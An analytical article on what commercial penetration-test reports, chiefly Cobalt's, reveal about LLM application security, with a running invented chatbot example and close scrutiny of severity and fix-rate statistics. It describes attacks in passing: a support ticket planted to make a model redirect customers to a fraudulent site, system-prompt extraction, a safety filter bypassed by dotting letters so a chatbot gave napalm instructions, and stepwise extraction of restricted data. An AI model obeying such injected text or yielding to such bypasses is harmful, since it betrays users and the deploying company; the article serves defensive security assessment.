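# What Commercial Penetration Tests Show About the Security of LLM Applications

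## What a penetration test of an LLM application measures

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attack on a computer system by hired testers, who then report the weaknesses they found. Companies have long bought these tests for their websites and networks, and they now buy them for LLM applications too. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to text. An LLM application is software that sends text from a user or another source to an LLM and uses the output. It also includes the web pages, interfaces, data stores and tools around the model, and many of the weaknesses testers find are in these parts.

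Some of the firms that sell these tests publish total results across their clients. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), for instance, draws on LLM tests that the company has carried out for customers since 2022. Each total is a count of entries in test reports, and each entry depends on many decisions by clients and testers, though readers naturally take the totals as a measure of how secure LLM applications are.

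### One engagement, from scoping to retest

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support chatbot. (The shop and its flaws are invented.) When a customer types a question on the shop's website, the shop's server combines it with standing instructions from the developers, called the system prompt, and sends both to a model that another company hosts. If the question is about shop policy, the server first searches help articles and old support tickets and adds the best matches to the text it sends. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For questions about a delivery, the model can call a tool that looks up orders in the shop's database. Staff read the conversations afterwards in an internal console.

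The shop hires a testing firm for an engagement, which is one contracted test with an agreed scope and duration. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the two sides set goals and rules and get management's approval before anyone attacks the system. Claranet (2024), a commercial testing provider, wrote a service description for UK public-sector buyers that has headings for a scoping document, a statement of work and the authority to test.

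The model complicates this scope because the shop does not own it. UK government guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (2024), requires explicit consent from any outside supplier whose software a test will review. Without that consent, the testers may have to test only what the shop built around the supplier's systems. The shop must also choose whether to test its live chatbot or a copy. A copy is safer, but NIST warns that copies usually differ from the live system and that testers can miss flaws as a result. For example, if the copy's document store held only ten made-up help articles, testers could not find a confidential ticket in it. If the shop leaves the staff console out of scope, the report will contain no findings about it, even if the console is weak.

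In the discovery phase, testers list the addresses, interfaces and software versions they can see and compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities. With a chatbot, they also try to get it to reveal its system prompt and the description of its order tool, and they trace every route by which outside text can reach the model. In the attack phase, they try to exploit each suspected weakness to confirm that it is real. NIST draws a loop from attack back to discovery because a successful exploit often exposes something new to test. Most testers also look for combinations of weaknesses. For example, the description of the order tool may be harmless in itself, but an attacker who has it knows exactly what input the tool accepts.

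Testers record each confirmed weakness as a finding, with a description, a severity rating and advice on repair. Many firms rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its stated properties. A serious finding is one the firm rates high or critical on whatever scale it uses. Under MHCLG's *How to do penetration tests*, guidance from the UK housing ministry, the lead tester should raise critical vulnerabilities at once rather than wait for the final report.

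After the test, the shop's staff sort the findings by risk, plan repairs and, if needed, book a retest. The testers then repeat the attack and mark the finding as resolved if the attack fails. Retesting works well for a web form but less well for a flaw in how the model reads text, because an attacker can word the same request in many ways and a retest with the original wording shows only that this wording no longer succeeds. NIST calls any assessment a snapshot of security at one moment. The chatbot's test results may become outdated quickly, since staff add documents every week and the supplier can replace the model.

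### Conventional and model-specific flaws

Some of the shop's weaknesses could exist in a website without a model. The order page might show any customer's order to anyone who changes the number in the web address, a fault known as broken access control. A search box might insert the user's text directly into a database query, which would let an attacker type in database commands, a fault known as SQL injection. Testers have reported conventional flaws like these for decades.

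Model-specific flaws depend on how a model handles text. The best known is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. The shop's server sends the model instructions, retrieved documents and the customer's question as one text. According to the testing firm AppSec Labs, the model "has no reliable way to tell an instruction from content". The attacker may be the customer in the chat or someone who filed a support ticket weeks ago. That ticket could include a line telling the assistant to send everyone who asks about refunds to a fraudulent website. When another customer asks about refunds, the search retrieves the ticket and the model may follow that instruction.

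Many findings belong to both classes. For example, a ticket can get the model to include JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in its reply. If the shop's server passes the reply to the web page without encoding it as harmless text, the reader's browser runs the script, which can act on the shop's site as that person. In a conventional application this would be cross-site scripting, and the missing step is the same, but here the script arrives through the model. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) describes this case and related ones, such as an application running model-written database queries unchecked. It advises treating the model like any other user and validating its output. *Large Language Models*, a guide by the testing firm MDSec, attributes such flaws to a common belief that systems behind the model do not face the outside world and so need less careful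 engineering.

The order tool raises the same difficulty. If it accepts any order number the model passes to it, a customer can get a stranger's order by asking for it. One tester might classify this as broken access control and another as prompt injection, and both would be right. The catalogues overlap as well. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database page for the general catalogue of software weaknesses, now has an entry for prompts that leave a model unable to separate user input from developer instructions. So any published split between old and new kinds of flaw depends partly on how testers choose to classify them. Cobalt's chart of the most common findings in LLM tests has separate bars for SQL injection, stored cross-site scripting and insecure output handling, although one flaw could fit under two of them.

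### The list that testers work from

Many testers start from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications when looking for model-specific flaws. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for an older list of web application risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, on August 3, 2026. The right-hand column below applies each risk to the invented chatbot.

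| Code | Risk | In the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | A planted ticket redirects customers to a fraudulent site |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | The bot quotes another customer's address |
| LLM03 | Excessive agency | The order tool can cancel orders, though the bot only needs to read them |
| LLM04 | Supply chain | The shop installs a model component that someone has tampered with |
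| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker slips false examples into the chats used to train the model |
| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption | A script sends long, costly questions and runs up the bill |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | The bot invents a refund rule |
| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the system prompt |
| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document search returns text from another company's files |
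| LLM10 | Improper output handling | A browser runs a script from the bot's reply |

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners supplies three-quarters of the ranking's weight and incidents from public vulnerability databases supply the rest, so the ranking doesn't show how often testers find each flaw. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams defending hard against it, so that fewer clean exploits reach the databases. Another possible reason is that these databases mostly catalogue flaws in products with many customers and would rarely list one in a single shop's own chatbot.

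The codes also change meaning between editions. Cobalt's 2025 report labels a denial-of-service case LLM04, following an early edition. LLM04 meant data and model poisoning in the 2025 edition and now means supply chain risks. Anyone comparing firms' figures by code first has to check which edition each firm used.

The list includes misinformation, although a traditional security tester would probably not have counted a wrong answer as a vulnerability. Cobalt distinguishes AI security from what it calls AI safety, meaning whether the system itself behaves well, and says its tests find problems of both kinds. In one of its case studies, testers got a tutoring bot for students to discuss human reproduction, which Cobalt presents as a vulnerability. A firm that counts such cases will report more findings from the same application than a firm that does not.

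### The published measures

Firms most readily quote the serious share, which is the number of serious findings divided by the number of all findings. It measures how likely a recorded finding is to be serious, not how many serious flaws an application has. In a hypothetical example, a firm tests 20 LLM applications and records 200 findings, 60 of them serious. It also tests 20 ordinary web applications and records 600 findings, 60 of them serious. The serious share is 30% for the LLM applications and 10% for the web applications, yet both kinds average three serious findings per application. The shares differ only because the web tests produced many more minor findings.

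The number of findings per engagement would have exposed this, particularly with a separate count for serious ones. A buyer probably wants to know how much a test will turn up, and this number measures that. However, it also grows with the scope and length of the test and depends on the tester's habits. For example, five pages that share one coding mistake can be reported as one finding or five.

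The share of engagements in which testers found a flaw at least once shows how common the flaw is among applications. Firms often report the flaw's share of all findings instead. Cobalt reports that SQL injection made up 19.4% of findings in its 2024 LLM tests, but those findings could be spread across most of the applications or concentrated in a few. In the invented set of 200 findings, 40 cases of SQL injection could come from two applications or from all 20.

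The fix rate is the share of findings that the testing firm has marked as resolved by a stated date. If a client fixes a flaw without telling the firm, the records still list it as open. The date matters because clients have had little time to fix recent findings. The method of averaging also matters. If two clients each fix all five of their findings and a third fixes 10 of 50, the pooled rate across all findings is 33%, but the typical (median) client has fixed everything. Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026) shows a similar gap. In it, Wade Baker, co-founder of the Cyentia Institute, which analyses Cobalt's test records, gives a pooled rate of about 50% for high-risk findings of all kinds and a median of 86% per organisation.

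Median time to fix is the easiest of these measures to misread, since it usually covers only the findings that were fixed. If a client has ten serious findings, fixes four of them after 5, 10, 20 and 30 days, and never fixes the other six, the median time to fix is 15 days even though most of the findings remain open. Baker prefers the half-life, which is the time it takes to resolve half of all findings, including those still open. The client in this example never reaches it. The two measures can differ greatly. In Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, he reports 67 days to fix across all test findings and a half-life of 3.2 years.

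Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* uses MTTR for the median time to resolve, while the company's LLM report of the same year spells it out as the mean. A few very slow repairs can pull a mean far above the median. The Cyentia Institute calculated a mean of 108 days and a median of 24 for one sample of vulnerabilities, counting open ones at their age so far.

### Test records and surveys

All of these measures come from engagement data, the records that testers and clients create. The same publications usually also report surveys of security managers and staff. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the April 2026 press release for its annual figures, combines both kinds of data in its headline and opening paragraph. The share of LLM findings rated high-risk comes from tests at more than 2,700 organisations, while the "one in five" comes from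 a research company's survey of 450 security professionals and doesn't measure how often the tested applications were breached. Another 18% of respondents were unsure whether their organisation had had an incident and 19% preferred not to answer, so at most about 43% answered no.

Surveys can cover matters that test records cannot, such as budgets, incidents and whether a company tests its LLM applications at all. But their accuracy depends on what respondents know. In the same survey, 57% of top executives believed that their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, compared with 15% of the practitioners who do the work. Survey figures are also easy to misreport. According to a headline in Cobalt's 2025 report, only one-third of respondents regularly test their AI deployments, but according to the text beneath it, one-third do not.

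## Cobalt's figures on how severe LLM findings are

Cobalt runs its penetration tests through an online platform and publishes an annual report on the results. In both the 2025 and 2026 editions, 32% of the findings from LLM tests were serious, compared with 13% and then 12% across all of Cobalt's tests. A finding from an LLM test is therefore more likely to be serious than one from Cobalt's other tests. Cobalt goes further and concludes that LLM applications are far riskier than other software. Whether they also have more serious flaws depends on how many findings each test produces, which Cobalt's free pages don't give for LLM tests.

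### Three annual editions

Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report 2024* (2024) does not give the share of LLM findings rated serious. It covers 4,068 engagements from 2023, with more than 39,000 findings, or about 9.6 per engagement. AI and LLM systems are one of eight kinds of target it lists, alongside web applications, APIs, mobile apps, internal and external networks, cloud settings and connected devices. Cobalt lists the three most common flaws in its AI tests as prompt injection, model denial of service (slowing or stopping a model with resource-heavy requests) and leaks of prompts or other confidential data. The report does not give percentages for these flaws or the number of AI tests, and it names no outside analyst. According to a Cobalt press release (2024), the AI tests were mainly of software products with built-in chatbots.

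Two testers' accounts give some idea of the range of findings. In one test, a model disclosed employee IDs and personal details on request. The testers checked that these were real by rephrasing the request and comparing the answers with outside sources. In another test, a chatbot's safety filter failed when the tester put dots between the letters of a request, and the chatbot gave instructions for making napalm. Cobalt doesn't give a severity rating for either finding.

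For the 2025 edition, Cobalt had the Cyentia Institute analyse more than 16,000 engagements at over 2,700 organisations. The 32% figure for LLM tests first appears in this edition and is about 2.5 times the 13% for all tests. Cobalt explains in *State of Pentesting 2025* (2025), a follow-up to a webinar, that it counted a finding as serious if both its likelihood and its impact were high or very high.

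The two percentages cover different periods. The LLM tests start in 2022, while the full dataset starts in 2015 according to Cobalt's *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), or in 2017 according to the method note in Cobalt's separate LLM report. Over ten years, the share of serious findings across all tests fell from 20% to 11%, so the 13% includes older tests with a higher share, and the gap looks smaller than it would against recent tests alone. Against the 11%, the LLM share would be 2.9 times as high.

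The 2026 edition covers five years of tests. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) and the download page for Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) both give a total of more than 16,500 engagements at nearly 3,000 organisations. The press release gives 2,700 organisations, and *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), by Cobalt's technology chief Gunter Ollmann, gives "over 1,500 customers". Cobalt does not explain the differences.

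| Edition | Period | Engagements of all kinds | Serious share, LLM tests | Serious share, all tests | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 4,068 | Not given | Not given | None named |
| 2025 | About ten years; LLM tests from 2022 | Over 16,000 | 32% | 13% | Cyentia Institute |
| 2026 | Five years | Over 16,500 | 32% | 12% | Cyentia Institute |

Cyentia calls its analysis independent. Cobalt says it exported metadata from its platform, removed details that could identify clients and gave the rest to Cyentia. Using an outside analyst makes arithmetic errors and selective reporting less likely. But Cobalt's testers had already decided what to record and how to rate it, and Cyentia could not repeat their tests.

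The LLM share was 32% in both editions, so the ratio rose from 2.5 to 2.7 only because the figure for all tests fell. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), Joe Brinkley, who directs the company's security research, argues that two steady years rule out a first-year effect of novelty or inexperience. The editions overlap, since a five-year window should include the LLM tests that Cobalt had already counted in 2025. Still, the combined share would have moved if the newer findings had been much less serious, unless there were very few of them. Brinkley is probably right that the 32% is not a first-year effect. However, the share would also stay steady if the cause were a lasting difference in how Cobalt tests LLM applications, rather than lasting insecurity.

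### The comparison group

Cobalt describes the 12% in several ways. The press release uses it as the figure for both the "overall dataset" and "all other vulnerabilities". Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) uses both "every other asset class" and "conventional software", while Ollmann writes of "traditional software". Cyentia, which calculated the figure, describes it as the rate across all pentests, which is probably correct. So Cobalt is comparing LLM applications with a mixture of websites, office networks, cloud settings and everything else it tests, probably including the LLM applications themselves.

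Including the LLM tests barely changes the 12%. If they supplied 1% of all findings, leaving them out would lower it only to 11.8%. Including networks and cloud settings matters more, because a chatbot on a website is most naturally compared with a website. Cyentia lists high-risk rates by type of test in the contents of the full 2026 report, which requires registration, but the free pages don't give the share of web application findings that were serious. In 2025 Cobalt said that LLM tests had the highest share of any type, so the share for web applications must have been below 32%, though it could still have been well above 13%.

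Cobalt's webinar announcement, *Inside the 2.7x Problem*, wrongly states that LLM applications have 2.7 times the rate of "any other asset type". The 12% is an average, so some types of test almost certainly have a higher share, and the multiple for them is smaller.

The 13% and 32% may also be based on different sets of findings. According to *Beyond the Scan*, SecurityCareers.help's summary of the 2025 edition, the 13% excludes informational findings, which pose little or no risk by themselves. Cobalt's LLM report describes the 32% as a share of all findings in LLM tests. If that total includes informational findings, excluding them would raise the 32% and widen the gap.

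The mix of industries cannot explain the gap by itself, because every industry's usual share of serious findings is far below 32%. In Cobalt's LLM report, the shares range from 8.0% in entertainment to 19.5% in the highest industry.

### How many LLM findings there were

None of these pages gives the number of LLM tests or findings, but the published percentages allow a good estimate of the number of findings. Cobalt's LLM report charts seven types of flaw from its 2024 LLM tests, each as a percentage of findings to one decimal place. Only certain totals can produce all seven percentages, because each type must have a whole number of findings. The smallest is 165, which would mean 32 findings of SQL injection (19.4%), 24 of insecure output handling (14.5%) and so on, down to four of the rarest type (2.4%).

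Larger totals can also fit, such as 330 with every count doubled. But if the true total were in the thousands, there would be only a roughly one in ten thousand chance that a total as small as 165 would match all seven percentages. The chart is therefore probably based on 165 findings or a small multiple of that.

The same method works for 2026. Brinkley gives the frequency of several flaw types and the percentage of each that testers rated serious. The smallest total that fits these figures is 402 findings, which would include 151 prompt injections, 52 of them serious, and 25 disclosures of sensitive information, seven of them serious.

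About 129 of the 402 findings (32%) were serious. If the findings were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The actual margin is somewhat wider because one careless development team can be responsible for several findings, but a gap of 20 points is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

These totals are hard to reconcile with Cobalt's webinar announcement, which mentions "thousands of AI and LLM application pentests". Every engagement in the 2025 data produced at least one finding, so 402 findings could come from at most 402 engagements. The more likely explanation is that the announcement is loosely worded, since Ollmann writes in Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* of thousands of penetration tests that include LLM applications. It is also possible that the percentages cover only a small part of the LLM tests.

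### Types of flaw and their severity

The table below combines the 2024 chart with Brinkley's 2026 figures. The last column is each type's share of findings multiplied by the percentage of that type rated serious, which gives its contribution to the overall 32%. A dash means Cobalt gives no separate figure in either source.

| Type of flaw | Share of LLM findings, 2024 | Share of LLM findings, 2026 | Rated serious, 2026 | Contribution to the 32%, in points |
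|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% | 12.9 |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% | 1.7 |
| Excessive agency | – | 4% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | – | 0.5% | 50% | 0.2 |
| SQL injection | 19.4% | – | – | – |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | – | – | – |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | – | – | – |
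| Overreliance on the model | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| All types without a figure | 32.8% | 41.5% | About 32% | About 13 |

Prompt injection's share more than tripled, from 11.5% to 37.6%. More of the applications may now read outside documents or use tools. Testers may also have become better at prompt injection, or may now use that label for flaws they once recorded as something else. The published figures don't show which of these changes caused the increase.

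About two-thirds of the prompt injections were not serious. Severity depends heavily on what the model can access. In one case study in the LLM report, a financial technology company had given a model access to transactions and user data to detect fraud. Testers used prompt injection to extract personal information and the names of database tables and columns, which would help an attacker plan further attacks. In another, a tool for analysing financial data refused direct requests for restricted information, but the tester obtained it by leading the model through intermediate steps, which Cobalt recorded as excessive agency. The same techniques would achieve much less against a chatbot that can only read public help pages.

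Brinkley sorts the flaw types into four groups by frequency and severity, but the boundaries depend on few findings. He places sensitive information disclosure in the "Danger Zone" and insecure output handling among "The Nuisances". If the total is 402, seven of 25 disclosure findings were serious, compared with 10 of 41 for output handling. One fewer serious disclosure finding would have given disclosure the lower rate. He calls insecure plugin design and model theft catastrophic, but their 50% rate of serious findings appears to come from one serious finding out of two.

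Cobalt does not say how many of the serious findings were conventional flaws, but the 2026 figures imply that at most about 41% were, assuming that Brinkley's breakdown and the 32% describe the same tests. The five types with severity figures account for about 19 of the 32 percentage points. The other 13 points come from types without a figure, which include SQL injection and other conventional flaws but also model-specific ones such as model denial of service. The limit rises to 49% if insecure output handling, which belongs to both classes, counts as conventional.

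Conventional flaws probably mattered more in 2024. Testers evidently tend to rate SQL injection as serious. In the 2024 annual report's table of the ten most common web flaws, which is based on 2023 tests, it accounted for 80% of the critical findings and 14% of the high ones, but only 2% of the medium ones and none below that. If testers rated four in five of the SQL injections in the 2024 LLM tests as serious, this flaw alone would have contributed about 16 percentage points to the share of findings rated serious. That would be half of the serious findings if the share for 2024 alone was also 32%.

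### Why the share can rise without more serious flaws

Cobalt compares the shares of findings that are serious, but several of its pages call the result a "rate", as if LLM applications produced 2.7 times as many serious findings. At the 2025 shares of 13% and 32%, an average test with 20 findings and an LLM test with eight (both totals are invented) would each yield about 2.6 serious ones. At the 2026 shares, LLM tests would have as many serious findings as Cobalt's average test if they had 37.5% as many findings overall. If they had more than that, they would also have more serious findings per test.

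LLM tests may record fewer minor flaws. Six of the ten types in the 2024 edition's table of web flaws are routine, such as missing browser security settings, outdated software, weak encryption options and pages that reveal a server's version number. Together they made up 45% of the findings in the table, and testers rated almost none of them high or critical. A tester can add several to a report in minutes. If 13% of a set of findings were serious, removing minor flaws that made up 45% of the set would raise the serious share to about 24%.

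Cobalt's LLM tests may well leave out many such findings. In the 2024 edition, Cobalt bases its approach to AI tests on the OWASP list for LLM applications, which has no entry for browser settings or encryption options. A client might also buy a separate web test for the same product, and the minor findings would then appear in that report. The only conventional flaws common enough to have their own bars in the 2024 LLM chart are SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, both of which are often serious. Minor flaws could be among the 32.8% of findings without a bar, but if the chart shows the seven most common types, no single type of minor flaw exceeded 2.4%.

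The 2026 figures support the same conclusion. Brinkley describes the risks of LLM applications as "additive, not substitutive", meaning that they have all the usual flaws of a web application plus new ones. If the test reports reflected this, around 12% of the conventional findings in them should be serious, as elsewhere. Applying 12% to all the types without a figure would make 24% of findings serious overall. To reach 32%, about a third of the findings of those types must have been serious. Either the tests left out many of the usual minor flaws, or conventional flaws are worse in LLM applications. The second is also possible, for example because companies often connect these applications to valuable data.

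According to SecurityCareers.help, Cobalt's AI testing finds more vulnerabilities than any other type of test, which goes against the idea that LLM tests produce few findings. If this means more findings per engagement, LLM tests must also yield at least 2.7 times as many serious findings as the average test, and Cobalt's warning would be hard to dismiss. But the claim is second-hand and comes without a number, and the same summary mistakenly applies the 19.4% figure for SQL injection to insecure output handling. The claim may be a garbled version of Cobalt's statement that LLM tests have the highest proportion of serious findings.

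The number of LLM engagements would largely settle the question. If the average Cobalt test still produces 9.6 findings, as in 2023, and 12% of them are serious, it produces about 1.15 serious findings. The estimated 129 serious LLM findings would match that average if they came from 112 engagements. If they came from 50, the average LLM test found more than twice as many serious flaws as the average Cobalt test, and if they came from 200, it found little more than half as many. Cobalt must know the number, since every engagement goes through its platform. To compare LLM applications with websites, Cobalt would also have to publish the number of serious findings per web test and the working days testers spent on each kind of engagement.

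## Cobalt's figures on how often LLM findings are fixed

Cobalt's clients resolve serious findings from LLM tests far less often than those from its other tests. In the 2025 edition of Cobalt's annual report, the rate was 21% for LLM tests and 69% for all tests. In 2026 the LLM rate rose to 38%, still the lowest for any type of test. The gap is too wide to be explained only by LLM findings being newer. Its causes are less clear, partly because a client can probably mark a finding as resolved in Cobalt's records without fixing anything.

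### Fix rates in the 2025 and 2026 editions

The table combines rates from Cobalt and its analyst, the Cyentia Institute, with a few that appeared only in other outlets. APIs are the interfaces programs use to exchange data. A dash means Cobalt's free pages give no clear figure.

| Findings | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM tests, serious | 21% | 38% |
| API tests, serious | 75.5% | 77.3% |
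| Web tests, serious | 73.5% | – |
| Cloud tests, serious | 68% | – |
| All tests, serious | 69% | – |
| All tests, every severity | 48% | 52% |

The web rate and the exact API rate for 2025 come from SecurityCareers.help, whose summary of that edition mislabels several types of flaw. The web rate is probably still right, because the site's API rate agrees with the "more than 75%" in SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), which also gives the cloud rate.

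The 2026 edition has no figure that clearly corresponds to the 69%. Its most prominent rate is the 86% of high-risk findings that the typical organisation resolves. This is a median across organisations, so comparing it with the 38% would exaggerate the gap. The other prominent rate, 52%, covers findings of every severity, according to the Cyentia Institute. Cobalt's press release describes it as if it covered only high-risk findings, but the institute's description is more consistent with the previous year's rate of 48% for all findings.

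API tests therefore offer the best comparison across both editions. The LLM fix rate was a little over a quarter of the API rate in 2025 and half of it in 2026. The size of the increase is uncertain because it is based on few findings. If the 2026 data contain about 130 serious LLM findings, as Cobalt's percentages suggest, the 38% has a margin of error of at least eight percentage points either way. Joe Brinkley, Cobalt's research director, gives a fix rate of 38.4%, which means that 1.6 serious LLM flaws stay open for every one that an organisation fixes, although he writes that two do.

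### How a finding comes to count as resolved

After a Cobalt tester confirms a flaw and sets its severity, the finding enters the Pending Fix state. If the client's developers repair the flaw, the client can submit the finding for a retest. Cobalt promises in *Remediate Findings*, a help page for clients, that the original tester will retest it within seven days and then either mark it as Fixed or return it to Pending Fix.

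The client can also mark the finding as Accepted Risk, which only requires choosing a reason. Cobalt suggests this when the risk is low or when the client plans to deal with it by non-technical means, such as requiring staff to check the chatbot's answers.

According to Cobalt's *Insights*, which explains the client dashboard, findings marked Fixed or Accepted Risk both count as resolved. The dashboard compares each client's rate with benchmarks from the 2026 annual report. That comparison would make little sense if the report counted only repairs, so the 38% probably includes accepted risks, even though the press release describes it as the share of issues "being fixed".

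Cobalt's LLM report attributes the low fix rate partly to companies that accept the risk of a flaw because they want to launch quickly. But if accepted risks count as resolved, formally accepting one raises the fix rate, so this explanation would apply only to clients that leave findings open without recording a decision.

Cobalt has no state for a partial mitigation. Suppose developers reduce the success rate of a prompt injection from 80% to 5%. A tester who tries the attack 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time, and in that case would mark the finding as Fixed. A tester who made more attempts would probably return it to Pending Fix. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) makes the general point that test methods designed for deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, work poorly on AI systems.

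Repairs that nobody retests count as unresolved. Free retesting ends after 6 or 12 months, depending on the client's plan, and always at least ten days before the contract ends. If a client repairs a flaw after free retesting ends, the record may never be updated. Some records are corrected later, but only if the client buys another test of the same system. According to Cobalt's *Findings*, testers then recheck all open and accepted findings from earlier tests.

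Cobalt's count may also include some unresolved flaws twice. According to its *Finding States*, a flaw that is still open at the next test gets the status Carried Over, and the exported data may include both the original entry and the new one. Cobalt doesn't explain how its annual report treats these entries. All these rules apply to every type of test, so they would widen the gap only if LLM clients behave differently, for example by returning less often for a second test.

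### Times to fix

In 2025, LLM tests had the lowest fix rate of any test type and the shortest time to fix, at 19 days. That figure covers only the serious findings that clients resolved, about a fifth of the total. Cobalt's LLM report labels it differently, but it is probably a median, since Brinkley treats it as one when he compares it with 36 days in 2026.

The published times for other findings differ in what they include:

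| Measure | Findings included | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 2025 edition | Resolved findings of every severity | 67 days |
| Median, 2025 edition | Resolved serious findings, all years | 50 days |
| Median, 2025 edition | Resolved serious findings, 2024 only | 37 days |
| Half-life, 2025 edition | All serious findings, including open ones | 104 days |
| Half-life, 2025 edition | All findings, including open ones | 3.2 years |
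| Half-life, 2026 edition | High-risk findings, best and worst tenth of organisations | 10 and 249 days |

The 19 days is best compared with the 50 days for resolved serious findings of all kinds. Both figures leave out findings that clients never resolved, which make up 79% of serious LLM findings but only 31% of serious findings overall. A half-life for LLM findings would avoid this problem. The full 2026 report includes half-lives by type of test, according to the Cyentia Institute, but Cobalt's free pages don't give the one for LLM tests.

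Accepted risks can also shorten the median, because the dashboard measures the time until a client either fixes a finding or accepts it. Suppose a client has ten serious findings, accepts three of them after 3, 5 and 7 days, and fixes two others after 40 and 60 days. The dashboard would show a fix rate of 50% and a median of 7 days. If it counted only the fixes, it would show a rate of 20% and a median of 50 days.

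### The effect of recent findings

A fix rate also depends on how long clients have had to fix the findings. At a hypothetical rate of 10% of open findings a month, clients would have fixed 27% of a batch after three months and 72% after twelve. Cobalt has tested LLM applications only since 2022, while its 2025 data on other systems go back about ten years. Some gap between the two fix rates would therefore appear even if clients treated both kinds of finding alike.

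Cobalt doesn't appear to adjust its fix rates for the age of findings. *Elevating Your Security Posture* notes that serious findings take more than a year to reach the 69% rate, which implies a lower rate for any recent batch. Cobalt does account for age in the half-life, which it estimates with survival analysis. This method counts an open finding as unresolved only up to its current age and assumes nothing about what happens later.

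By a rough calculation, the more recent discovery of LLM findings could explain only part of the gap. Suppose clients had resolved serious LLM findings at the same pace as serious findings in general, reaching half after 104 days and levelling off at 69%. If the number of new LLM findings had doubled every year, clients would have resolved nearly 60% of them by the time Cobalt compiled the 2025 edition. If the number had grown tenfold every year, most findings would have been only months old, but clients would still have resolved about 46%. The actual rate was 21%, and even the 38% in 2026 is below both estimates. Clients must have fixed LLM findings more slowly than others, or left more of them open permanently.

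The age of the findings may do more to explain the change between the two editions, in which the LLM fix rate rose by 17 points and the median time to fix rose from 19 to 36 days. Brinkley says teams fixed the easy flaws first and have now moved on to harder ones, but both numbers would also rise if the same findings grew older. For example, a client with ten serious findings might fix two, after 15 and 23 days, for a fix rate of 20% and a median time of 19 days. If by the following year it had fixed two more from the same batch, after 49 and 200 days, its rate would be 40% and its median 36 days, even though it worked the same way throughout.

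The 2026 data probably include most of the LLM findings from the 2025 edition, so some of this must have happened. Cobalt could distinguish between the two explanations by publishing the share of each year's findings that clients resolved within a fixed period, such as 90 days.

### Repairing an access check and reducing prompt injection

The most common explanation for the low LLM fix rate is that prompt injection, unlike a missing access check, has no complete fix. On the invented shop's order page, a developer can add the missing check by making the server refuse a request if the account on the order isn't the one logged in. The check produces the same result every time, and a tester can confirm it with a few requests.

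No such comparison is available for prompt injection. Brinkley points out that developers can't clean the input as they would to prevent cross-site scripting, because the model has to understand the text in context. A support ticket containing the words "ignore the old refund policy" could be an attack or a note from a colleague. Developers can still filter the model's input and output and tighten the system prompt. Cobalt's testers recommended all of these for the tutoring bot that discussed unsuitable topics with students. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the attacker can keep trying new wordings.

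Developers have more control over what a successful injection can do. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Adrian Furtuna, founder of the testing company Pentest-Tools.com, recommends strict formats for tool requests, checks on the model's output before other software acts on it, human approval for consequential steps and minimal access for the model. These are ordinary engineering measures. If the shop's order tool takes the customer's identity from the login session instead of from the model, an injected instruction can't make it fetch another customer's order, however the attacker words it. Cobalt advised the company whose fraud-detection model leaked personal data to restrict the model to the data fields it needed.

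So a client can sometimes resolve a serious finding even though the model remains vulnerable to prompt injection. Whether the finding counts as fixed may depend on how the tester described the flaw. After the change to the order tool, a finding titled "the chatbot reveals other customers' orders" would pass a retest, but one titled "the chatbot obeys instructions in support tickets" would fail. Neither Cobalt nor Furtuna gives attack success rates before and after these measures, so their advice is evidence of what practitioners recommend, but not of how much it helps.

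### How well the explanations fit the figures

Prompt injection made up about 40% of the serious LLM findings in the 2026 data. If clients resolved none of these, they must have resolved about 64% of the other serious LLM findings to reach 38% overall. That is close to the 69% for serious findings of all kinds in 2025, so the lack of a complete fix for prompt injection could account for most of the gap. But this is the extreme case, and if clients resolved a quarter of the prompt injections, the rate for the rest would be about 47%, which must have another cause.

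The explanation fits the 2025 edition much less well. In Cobalt's 2024 LLM tests, SQL injection was more common than prompt injection and may have accounted for around half of the serious findings. Developers have known how to prevent SQL injection for decades. If the 2024 findings are typical of the 2025 dataset, clients left more than half of the SQL injections unresolved, even if every finding they resolved was a SQL injection. Prompt injection's share of LLM findings also more than tripled between the two editions. Under this explanation, that should have lowered the fix rate, but the rate rose. The greater age of the findings may have hidden such an effect.

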